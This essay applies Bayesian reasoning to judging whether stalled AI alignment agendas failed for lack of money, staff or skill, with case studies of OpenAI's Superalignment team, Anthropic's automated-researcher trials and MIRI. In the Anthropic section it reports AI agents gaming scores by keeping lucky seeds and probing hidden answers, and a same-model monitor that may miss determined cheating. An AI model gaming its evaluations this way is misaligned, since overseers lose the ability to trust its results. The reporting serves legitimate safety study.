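Five independent failures with a = 0.2 each multiply the odds by 0.84, which together lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.29. About seven such failures lower the odds as much as one failure with a = 0.9. So even if a defender is right that each of the five trials was probably inadequate, the five together are still evidence against the agenda.

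Repeated failures are much weaker evidence when the trials are not independent. Suppose that five teams tried to build the invented agenda's goal-reading tool, and all of them used the same small model because it was the only one they could afford. The model was either adequate for all five trials or too small for all of them, so there is a 0.2 chance that every trial was adequate and a 0.8 chance that none was. The probability that a true idea fails five times is then 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.2)⁵, or just over 0.8, and the judge's belief falls only to 0.44. Most of that fall comes from the first failure, and a hundred more failures with the same model would hardly change the judge's belief.

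| Chance that a trial was adequate (a) | Belief after one failure | After five independent failures | After five failures with one shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column describes the situation of Prout's followers, since every sample of chlorine had been purified by the same kind of method. A critic who counted each measurement as a separate failure would have been far too confident that Prout was wrong.

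Real cases usually fall between the two extremes, so anyone judging them has to look at what the trials had in common, such as the model, the software, the supervisor or the length of the grants. A defender who blames all the failures on one obstacle makes a stronger claim than one who offers a different excuse for each, because the single explanation implies that a team without that obstacle would probably have succeeded, and such a team may already exist.

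If an idea is too vague for anyone to turn into an experiment, the idea itself is the shared obstacle, and every trial of it will be inadequate. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a trial's chance of being adequate doesn't depend on whether the idea is good.

### Lowering a after seeing the result

When a trial fails, Bayes's rule lowers both the probability that the idea is true and the probability that the trial was adequate. It makes both updates at once, from a single use of the failure. Defenders sometimes reason that since the trial failed, it was probably a poor trial, and so its failure shows little. The first step is sound, but anyone who then puts the lowered probability of adequacy back into the formula is counting the same failure twice.

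Suppose a defender began 90% sure of the idea and 90% sure that the trial was adequate, with s at 0.8 as before. After the failure, he should be about 72% sure of each. Suppose he now decides that a was 0.72 all along and repeats the calculation, starting again from 90% belief in the idea. His belief in the idea comes out at 79%. If he repeats this twice more, using the newly lowered a each time, it rises to 86% and then 89%. He is almost back to his original 90%, although he has learned nothing about the trial except that it failed.

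He may lower a if he learns something about the trial other than its result. For example, the logs may show that a fault in the code fed the tool the wrong files, and that fault would have been there whatever the result. He can test his reasoning by asking whether the same fault would have made him distrust a success.

People search for faults much harder after a failure, and nearly every project has some, so any assessment of whether a failed trial was adequate should correct for this bias. If staff also left and machines also broke down in the trials that succeeded, departures and breakdowns are weak evidence that the failed one was inadequate.

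### Newton's theory and the speeding Moon

Philosophers have used the same rule to study how scientists divide blame between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions. The best-known example, Jon Dorling's from 1979, seems at first to favour the defenders of stalled agendas.

Astronomers had observed that the Moon's motion was gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, which astronomers took as a triumph for the theory. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation no longer fitted the observations. Yet astronomers lost little confidence in Newton's theory. They blamed the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

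Dorling estimated that an astronomer of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. When he applied Bayes's rule to the conflict with observation, the theory's probability fell only to 0.897, while the assumption's fell to 0.003. So it can be rational to put nearly all the blame on an assumption that seemed more likely than not, and to remain almost as confident in the theory as before.

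A defender might hope for the same result, with his core idea in the place of Newton's theory and "the trial was adequate" in the place of the assumption about tides. He can't have it, for a reason that Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, made clear. Newton's theory escaped because nearly all its serious rivals had the same trouble with the Moon. Dorling reckoned that only about 2% of them, weighted by how plausible they seemed, would have led anyone to expect the speeding up. If r is that share, his formula is:

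new odds of the theory = old odds / (1 + r × odds of the auxiliary assumption)

With r at 0.02, old odds of 9 for the theory and odds of 1.5 for the auxiliary assumption, the theory's new odds are 9/1.03, or about 8.7, which corresponds to the probability of 0.897 above. The astronomers' preference for Newton mattered much less. When Dorling swapped the starting probabilities, giving the theory 0.6 and the assumption 0.9, the theory still fell only to 0.56, while the assumption fell to 0.067.

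For a stalled agenda, the main rival to the core idea is simply that it is false, and anyone who believes that expects the agenda to fail. So r is close to 1. With Dorling's starting values and r at 1, the core idea falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and the probability that the trial was adequate falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The defender is then entitled to say that the trial was probably inadequate, but he also has to give up some of his confidence in the idea. (Dorling gives this case too. The odds of the theory are multiplied by the probability that the auxiliary assumption was false, which is the formula for one failure with s set to 1.)

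Dorling contrasted the Moon case with Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer. When living standards rose, Marxists could blame an auxiliary assumption, but nearly every rival theory had led people to expect the rise, so Dorling thought it still counted heavily against Marx's theory. A stalled agenda is much more like the Marx case than the Moon case.

### Objections to the calculation

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, called Dorling's example a homework problem whose task is to find starting probabilities that give the answer scientists actually reached. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she pointed out that if the theory and the auxiliary assumption swap places throughout, the same arithmetic puts the blame on the theory instead of the assumption. The calculation shows what someone with certain beliefs should conclude, but she argued that it cannot show whether those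 beliefs were warranted. Even Hartmann (2024), who thinks Bayesian methods are making progress, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

Mayo is right about the starting probabilities. An enthusiast at 0.9 and a sceptic at 0.1 will still disagree after any one failure. But they may be able to agree on the multiplier, 1 − as, because it depends on the trial and not on how much either likes the idea. If they settle on 0.28, the enthusiast moves to 0.72 and the sceptic to 0.03. A judge can then usefully tell both that the failure should cut anyone's odds by about 70%. The same goes for r, since critics must, on their own view, expect a failure.

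Michael Strevens made a different complaint in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He argued that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem of dividing blame has no solution. His alternative isolates the part of a failed prediction's effect that comes from learning that the theory and the auxiliary assumption are not both true. This gives the formula for one failure with s = 1. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplification is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the original problem. Strevens published an answer the same year.

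The dispute matters here because a real result usually contains more information than "it failed". Dorling's example was the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect was wrong by a factor of two, and nobody could say why. Yet if there were no such currents, a result even that close would have been extremely improbable, so physicists took the experiment as strong support for the theory. (Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.)

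The invented agenda could have a near miss of the same kind. Suppose its supporters promise that their tool will identify eight of ten planted goals, each drawn from a list of twenty, and it identifies three. The critics had expected a score close to chance, but guessing would get three or more right only about 1% of the time. The supporters' promise was wrong, but the result should still raise the judge's belief that goals are readable at all. If she enters it as a plain failure, the formula will lower that belief instead.

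### What should set a

Everything so far depends on a, and a defender's opinion is a poor source for it. In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) distinguish the purely logical problem, in which nothing makes one assumption more suspect than another, from the problem scientists usually face, in which they know more about the assumptions. To estimate a, the judge needs that kind of further information about the trial.

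Mayo distinguishes between having positive grounds for thinking that an auxiliary assumption is false and merely not having ruled out that it is false. She thought that the Moon's motion alone put astronomers in the second position, although Dorling's 0.003 describes the first. "You can't show that four people were enough" is also a claim of the second kind, so it leaves the value of a uncertain and doesn't justify setting it at 0.2. If the judge can say only that a is between 0.2 and 0.9, she should report that her belief is now between 0.22 and 0.46.

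Under Mayo's stricter rule, a failure doesn't show that a theory is wrong unless a severe test has ruled out an error in the auxiliary assumption. This protects a good idea from being rejected after one bad trial. But if the rule were applied to each trial separately, an agenda could fail any number of weak trials without becoming less credible, which is a reason to prefer the Bayesian sum here.

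Positive grounds come from testing the auxiliary assumption separately, which Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, regards as how scientists really solve such problems. For a goal-reading tool, the researchers could first plant something in the model that both sides agree a working tool would find, such as a fixed reply to a nonsense word. Suppose a working tool finds it 95% of the time and a broken one 10% of the time, and that the only doubt about the trial is whether the tool works, with a at 0.5. If the tool finds the reply, a rises to about 0.9, and a later failure to find the planted goal lowers belief in the core idea to 0.22. If it misses the reply, a falls to about 0.05, and the later failure leaves belief at 0.49. A defender can honestly get something close to Dorling's result this way, because a tool that misses the reply is as awkward for the critics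 as for the supporters, since neither side expected it.

A check like this covers only the tool. For money, staff and time, the best evidence is the list of requirements that people wrote before the trial, together with what similar successful trials needed. The founders may also have implied a figure for a. Suppose they were 90% sure of the idea, took s to be 0.8 and told a donor in 2021 that the project had a 65% chance of success. Then 0.9 × a × 0.8 = 0.65, so a was about 0.9. If they now say that a was 0.2, they should have told the donor that the chance of success was about 14%.

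## Judging the claim that there was too little money, computing power or staff

Funding appeals in alignment often start from a headcount of the whole field. In early 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was working at OpenAI by that summer, argued that far too few people were working on alignment. By his figures, about 300 people (counting generously) worked full-time on technical AI safety, against perhaps 100,000 in machine learning as a whole. At OpenAI, about seven of roughly 400 employees worked on aligning systems more capable than people. He wanted billion-dollar projects that would employ the best researchers in machine learning.

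Aschenbrenner also wrote that the slow progress so far was close to zero evidence that alignment is too hard, because the same effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. This amounts to setting a, the probability that the trial was adequate, at about zero. That is too low, because an effort can be far too small to solve a problem and still be large enough to produce an early sign. The effort of that time had already produced one result he found promising, a paper on detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on human supervision.

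Two AI safety researchers similarly argued in 2026 that almost nobody was working on how to make superintelligent systems (systems much smarter than people) share human values or follow instructions. They said most of the field did related work, such as measuring what models can do or advising on policy. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, disagreed and estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work. He prefers methods that would keep working however capable AI becomes, and he agreed that people underrate such work, but he thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work on present systems doesn't help. The two researchers later called the title of their piece unnecessarily provocative.

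Much of this disagreement is about whom to count. A defender can get a small number by counting only the people who work directly on superintelligence, while a critic can get a large one by including everyone who makes today's models more honest. Anyone judging the claim should therefore settle on a definition before looking at totals. They also need the agenda's own staff list and budget, because most of the few hundred people counted across the field may have been working on something else.

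### Tests of a funding appeal

The first figures to find are what the funder promised, what the team requested and what it received. If the team received far less than the funder had promised, the trial both had planned never took place. If it received everything it requested, its supporters have to explain why the request was too small. Some teams ask for less than they need because they expect a refusal, and drafts and emails from the time may show this. Refused requests are especially useful because each one records work the team wanted to do.

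Changes in an agenda's budget can also help show whether a lack of resources held it back. Suppose its staff grew from three to twelve. The judge can compare progress on the original problem, rather than the number of papers, in the two years before and the two years after. She should allow for some delay, because new researchers take months to become useful and take up the time of the people who train them. If the agenda still made no more progress, a shortage of staff was probably not the main obstacle. The defender can reply that the work needs a minimum level of resources, perhaps a computer large enough to train a certain model, and that twelve people without one are no better off than three, but he then has to say what that minimum is.

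Another way to test the claim is to compare rival agendas. If a funder gave two groups of four people the same money in the same year, and only one group produced the early sign of progress it had promised, lack of money doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is fair only if the two kinds of work cost about the same. Two mathematicians can work for years on their salaries alone, but a group examining large models needs many expensive chips. Funders also tend to give more to agendas that are already doing well, so a large budget may be a result of success as well as a cause of it.

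The judge should then ask what more money would buy, however small the total so far. The invented agenda's supporters, for example, should be able to estimate how many more planted goals their tool would find with another $1 million. Aschenbrenner's proposal contained no such estimate. He compared the effort he wanted with the moon landing, which shows how important he thought the problem was but not what the first $10 million would produce.

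### When money makes a bad idea look good

A funder who accepts the appeal faces the opposite danger, that money may make a bad programme look successful. Lakatos remarked that a brilliant school of scholars, "backed by a rich society" that would pay for a few well-planned tests, might succeed in pushing any fantastic programme ahead, or in overthrowing any chosen piece of established knowledge. He thought imaginative people who search hard enough will probably find some new evidence even for an absurd programme. This is a problem for his own standard of progress, which relies on confirmed new predictions, because a rich programme can afford to test so many that some will probably come true.

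The probability model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a version of a true idea has an 80% chance of passing some test, and a version of a false idea has a 2% chance of passing by luck. If a team makes one attempt and passes, a judge who began at 0.5 should move to about 0.98. Now suppose that a sponsor pays for many attempts, each with a different version of the idea, and the team announces only the best. A true idea will almost certainly pass at least once. But so, increasingly, will a false one:

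| Attempts | Chance that a false idea passes at least once | Belief after the team announces a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 150 | 95% | 0.51 |

The figures assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently. After 150 attempts, an announced success is almost no evidence for the idea, but 150 failures would be very strong evidence against it, because a true idea would hardly ever fail that often. Heavy spending therefore makes success less informative and failure more informative.

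The remedy is another test of the same difficulty that nobody used to choose the winner. If the best of the 150 versions passes it at the first attempt, the judge's belief goes back up to 0.98. She therefore needs to know how many attempts the money paid for and whether the team kept a test in reserve.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The best-documented claim that an alignment agenda had too few resources concerns a team that OpenAI announced on 5 July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the team the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Their core idea was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. The team would align this first system, then check the result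 by searching for bad behaviour and by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. It would then use vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems step by step.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained.

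*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra graphics chips in between, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. One source said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike had publicly described a shortage when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

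Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have held a grudge. They agreed about the shortage but disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, while one said it had been there from the start. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

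Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the 20% was meant to be calculated, which one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. An allocation of 1% to 2% was far too little under the first two readings, but under the third it was still on schedule when OpenAI disbanded the team.

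OpenAI gave a different account in its reply to five American senators, who wrote to the company in 2024 about its safety practices. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the actual percentage was. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years. Kwon also wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

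The announcement partly supports this reading, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also said the computing power was for superintelligence alignment, and described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate. If OpenAI counted that work towards the 20%, it widened the promise after making it.

The judge doesn't have to settle whether OpenAI kept its promise by spending the computing power elsewhere, because the team itself had very little of it either way. That small share, the refused requests and the early end, after ten months of a planned four years, all bear on whether the core idea had an adequate trial. The funding appeal is also much stronger than most because the promise came before the failure, the requests have witnesses, and a named co-leader complained. Staff numbers support the appeal less, since the team ended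 with more than three times the seven people Aschenbrenner had counted at OpenAI in early 2023. Losses continued after the team closed, however. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that August that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people) had left.

The appeal still has gaps. OpenAI never explained why the work needed 20% rather than 5%, so the company's offer doesn't establish how much the idea required. Kahn's source didn't describe the ambitious ideas that the shortage held back, so outsiders can't estimate what more chips would have produced. The team's best-known paper, published in December 2023, described experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. This was a sensible first step, because people will one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves, but it was far from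 an automated researcher.

OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about the agenda. In their reply to Leike, as Kahn reported it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised testing models under development much more than working out how to make future ones safe. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported OpenAI saying it was redistributing the team's work across the company. A funder that now prefers another approach will withhold resources from the old one whether or not its core idea is true, so the refusals are not evidence against the idea.

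### The automated researcher, tried again

Leike moved to Anthropic, another AI company, where researchers have since tried the core idea with far more capable models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave AI agents the problem from the OpenAI team's paper. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

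Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' two most promising methods also worked on mathematics tasks, but only one of them worked on programming tasks.

The agents also found ways of cheating that none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

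Wen and colleagues suspected that this last failure came from how they had run the test rather than from a fundamental limit. This is a good claim of implementation failure because they explained that they had asked the model for its preference in only one simple way, and named two other ways to try. If those also produce nothing, their explanation will no longer hold.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the larger trial, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each, they gave a small open model to five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to improve. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the model for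 about half an hour on one chip, received a score from a separate program and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score came from three to five public tests of the behaviour. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half of the distance to a perfect score. The researchers combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90% of the distance on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also forbade the agents to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or to train on the tests.

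Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the behaviour. Each was the best of many attempts, so Lakatos's remark applies, but Chen and colleagues had kept some tests in reserve. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Models trained with them did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that draws a model into conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and whose results had not been used to choose the methods. In a separate check, agents that improved a model on just one test found nothing that carried over to others.

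For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not test and revise their proposals, and the agents' result was partly luck because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

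The most direct trial of the Superalignment plan was smaller. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The model trained on the best one, which used about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after full training. But Petri was not an independent test here, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to its 158 on an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI, whereas the Superalignment team had planned for systems much smarter than people.

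### What the later trials say about the original appeal

These results make it harder to interpret the Superalignment team's end as a failure of its theory. An AI system can do at least some alignment research well, so a critic who concluded in 2024 that the core idea was hopeless was partly wrong.

These results give less support to the claim that the team failed for lack of computing power. An agent in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour to run, against the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips used for training. But the experiment required a model that could read papers, write code and learn from failed attempts over many hours, and no such model existed in 2023. Building one also cost vastly more than running it. With its full 20%, the OpenAI team might have carried out better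 experiments on supervision, but it probably could not have produced these results. Its position was partly like that of Prout's followers, who needed more than a bigger budget for purifying chlorine.

Cheap agents could also change how people judge funding appeals. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers constantly ask how well an idea would work if someone spent a given number of chip-hours on it, and that agents could now find out. The agents would also record every failed attempt, which human researchers seldom publish. If a program can score progress on an agenda, a donor could pay for a few hundred attempts before deciding on a large grant.

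Failure in such a trial would be stronger evidence against the methods the agents tried than against the core idea, because agents tend to stay close to the existing literature. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods tried on sycophancy built on one published technique. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that started without one. That may mean the agents don't need human direction, or that the scoring rewards refining known methods and gives little opportunity to show that a new idea works.

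Anthropic's researchers have tested automated alignment research only on problems that can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the larger study, is better described by the longer version of its title, which includes "Well-characterized", because every behaviour already had a good test that somebody had to design. Chen and colleagues state that their results may not carry over to open-ended research, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a method they reported. However, the monitor was the same model as the agents, and they note that the agents were not trying hard to hide, so it might have missed a more determined cheat.

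The Superalignment plan depended on the harder kind of research. Its leaders wanted to align the automated researcher first and then trust it with problems whose solutions people cannot easily check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving explain how this could go wrong even if the AI system is not trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research has no clear measure of success, so automated research could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then train a dangerous successor, believing it was safe. This is worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have no solution can stop. A trial in which a program scores every answer against a known standard can't show how often such mistakes would go unnoticed.

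OpenAI said in its announcement that it would count the problem as solved only if the team also produced evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. Supporters who now seek money for the untested part could promise something like this: "With six researchers and $2 million, within a year we will have a review procedure that finds at least eight in ten of the serious mistakes that another group has hidden in the agents' research." A critic who thinks such work is too hard to check would expect it to find far fewer. Even a success would leave some doubt, because deliberately hidden mistakes may be easier to find than those that people and AI systems both tend to make.

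## Judging the claim that the wrong people tried

Scientists blame one another's ability far more often than they blame their theories, as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn observed in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). Most research, he wrote, is normal science, in which people take the current theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. When an attempt fails, "Only the practitioner is blamed, not his tools." If a chemist guesses that an unknown sample contains a certain salt and her test finds none, her colleagues conclude that she guessed badly, and nobody doubts chemistry.

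Kuhn compared these problems to crosswords and chess puzzles, which helps to show when it is reasonable to blame the solver. Someone who can't solve a newspaper's chess puzzle is right to blame herself, because the person who set it has already found the answer. But if a stranger scatters some pieces over a board and tells her that White can win in three moves, she may fail because there is no such win. Researchers in an established science have nearly the same assurance as the newspaper's reader, because their theories have already solved many similar puzzles and everyone agrees on what counts as a solution. Even so, Kuhn thought that when the most brilliant people in a field fail repeatedly, their colleagues may begin to blame the theory.

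Astrology was Kuhn's example of a field without such puzzles. Astrologers admitted that their forecasts often failed, and they had sensible explanations: the tables of planetary positions were inaccurate, and few people knew the exact moment of their birth. Kuhn didn't consider these explanations unscientific, because doctors and weather forecasters explain their failures in much the same way. But a forecast could fail for so many reasons that no astrologer could use the failure to improve his methods, and his colleagues didn't think less of him for it.

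Supporters who say the wrong people worked on an agenda assume that its problem has a solution and that better people would find it. They can rarely take this for granted in alignment, because the field has no theory that most researchers accept, and researchers often disagree about what would count as a solution. Supporters therefore need evidence that the people were at fault.

### Tests of a team appeal

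A supporter who names the skill a failed team lacked is predicting that a team with that skill would probably test the idea properly. Suppose programmers tried and failed to build the invented agenda's goal-reading tool, and a supporter says the work needed mathematicians. If the programmers' trial had only a 20% chance of being adequate, their failure lowers a judge's belief in the core idea from 0.5 to 0.46, as calculated earlier. But the supporter has implied that a trial by mathematicians would have a much higher chance of being adequate, perhaps 90%. If the mathematicians also fail, the judge's belief falls to 0.19. So the judge should find out whether independent teams with substantially different skills have also stalled, because failures with a shared cause give little more evidence than one failure.

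Anyone judging the claim should also check whether documents from before the failure, especially job advertisements, mention the missing skill. If an agenda's leaders advertised for mathematicians for three years and found none, its supporters have a good case. Their case is weaker if the leaders advertised for programmers, hired good ones and mentioned mathematicians only after failing. People sometimes learn what a problem requires by failing at it, but then they should be able to identify the step they couldn't complete.

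Outsiders also need to be able to inspect the work. A mathematician can often tell from a failed proof whether the author missed a standard technique or was trying to prove something false, but she can't tell which if the author only announces that the proof failed.

Researchers leave organisations for many reasons, and what they work on next is usually better evidence of those reasons than what they write when they resign. Their choice is limited, however, to work that someone will fund. Researchers who continue with the same idea elsewhere, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, probably left because of conditions at their old employer. If they could have continued but took up a rival idea instead, they have probably lost faith in the old one.

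### Two programmes at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest organisations in alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it turned to alignment in about 2003. It has since run two research programmes that are easy to confuse.

Agent foundations, a main focus from 2013, is a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that reason and act to achieve goals. Its researchers asked, for example, how an agent should reason about a larger world that contains it. One of their best-known published results, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved.

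The other programme began in 2017, and MIRI published very little about it. In *2018 Update* (Soares 2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train nearly all modern AI systems. They wanted systems built in the new way to be understandable from the start. They tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

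Soares wrote that none of MIRI's researchers expected the work to die soon, and that some hoped it would eventually open a way to attack every basic alignment problem. By December 2019 MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares, one of the people who knew the project best, didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory.

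Lack of money is a poor explanation. MIRI (2017) announced that its December fundraiser had passed its third and final target. In 2020, when Soares gave his verdict, MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, exceeding its main forecast of $6.8 million largely because of the pandemic. Donors had given about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled, and it expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021.

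A shortage of staff is more plausible, at least for the early years. MIRI set out to hire ten new researchers in 2018 and 2019, and had gained two by the time of its 2018 fundraiser.

It is harder to argue that MIRI had the wrong kind of people. Soares had written in advance that the new research directions could make good use of excellent engineers from many backgrounds, whereas MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician. He added that hires would no longer have to share the existing researchers' taste in problems quite so closely. MIRI then recruited Edward Kmett, a prolific and well-known Haskell developer. Kmett was only one hire, but supporters who now say that the project needed better programmers have to explain what he lacked. If they say instead that it needed mathematicians after all, they have to explain why Soares thought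 otherwise.

### What secrecy hides

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. Soares worried that an idea about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he thought it was very hard to know in advance which ideas would. He thought an idea like interval arithmetic would be safe to publish, because it tracks the error in a calculation without making the calculation faster. But probability theory, which had no obvious use for recognising pictures of cats, became central to the development of machine learning. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, and that writing for outsiders took time.

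His reasons may have been good, but the policy leaves outsiders in the position of evaluators who know only that the people in the apple programme were no healthier. MIRI's researchers may never have finished the software, or they may have finished it and found the system as hard to understand as any other. Or they may have been making progress, but too slowly to finish before powerful AI arrives. For a funder, the first might justify another attempt, the second would suggest that something was wrong with the theory, and the third might be a reason to hire more people. Soares wrote that slow progress was part of why he and his colleagues lost hope, but his statement doesn't rule out any of the three.

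Secrecy prevents a new team with different skills from trying the same idea, which would be the best test of the claim that the wrong people tried. Other researchers may even repeat the failed work without knowing it.

A defender could argue that secrecy spoiled the trial. Soares had predicted that secrecy would make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful outside criticism and raise money, and he expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He wrote this before the failure, which helps the defence, but he also expected the policy to speed up the research overall. Anyone who blames secrecy for the failure has to say that he was wrong about the overall effect.

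Outsiders do know that the people who could see everything lost most of their hope, despite having staked several years and their reputations on the work. This should lower an outsider's confidence in the idea more than a bare report of failure would. But it doesn't settle the matter, because Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and a few stayed on the project to try to rescue it.

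MIRI could let outsiders learn more without publishing everything. Two reviewers, one of them sceptical, could read the records in confidence and report which planned experiments the team had run and where the work had stopped. MIRI might also reconsider the policy itself. Soares wrote in 2018 that the danger of sharing would matter less if human-level AI was close, because there would be less time for others to put the ideas to harmful use. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was nine years. (He did add that he wouldn't want to rely on a plan that was safe only if AI arrived soon.)

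MIRI staff have continued to defend the decision to try. In 2025 one employee, speaking for himself, called a failed research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021 but was apparently describing the directions begun in 2017. He may be right, since a project with a one-in-ten chance of an enormous benefit can be worth funding even though it will probably fail. But judging that requires knowing what chance MIRI gave the project at the start. The same employee thought MIRI's estimates of its chances had been fairly accurate. Outsiders could check this if MIRI published those estimates alongside the outcomes. MIRI has published forecasts before. In its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in predicting how much progress MIRI would make that year in each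 of its research areas.

### What happened to agent foundations

The December 2020 verdict did not apply to agent foundations, which was still producing results. That year Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that doesn't take the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when all the possibilities being considered may be wrong.

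MIRI soon had much more money. In May 2021, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it $15.6 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. If a researcher cost $250,000 a year, the anonymous gift alone could have paid for ten more researchers straight away.

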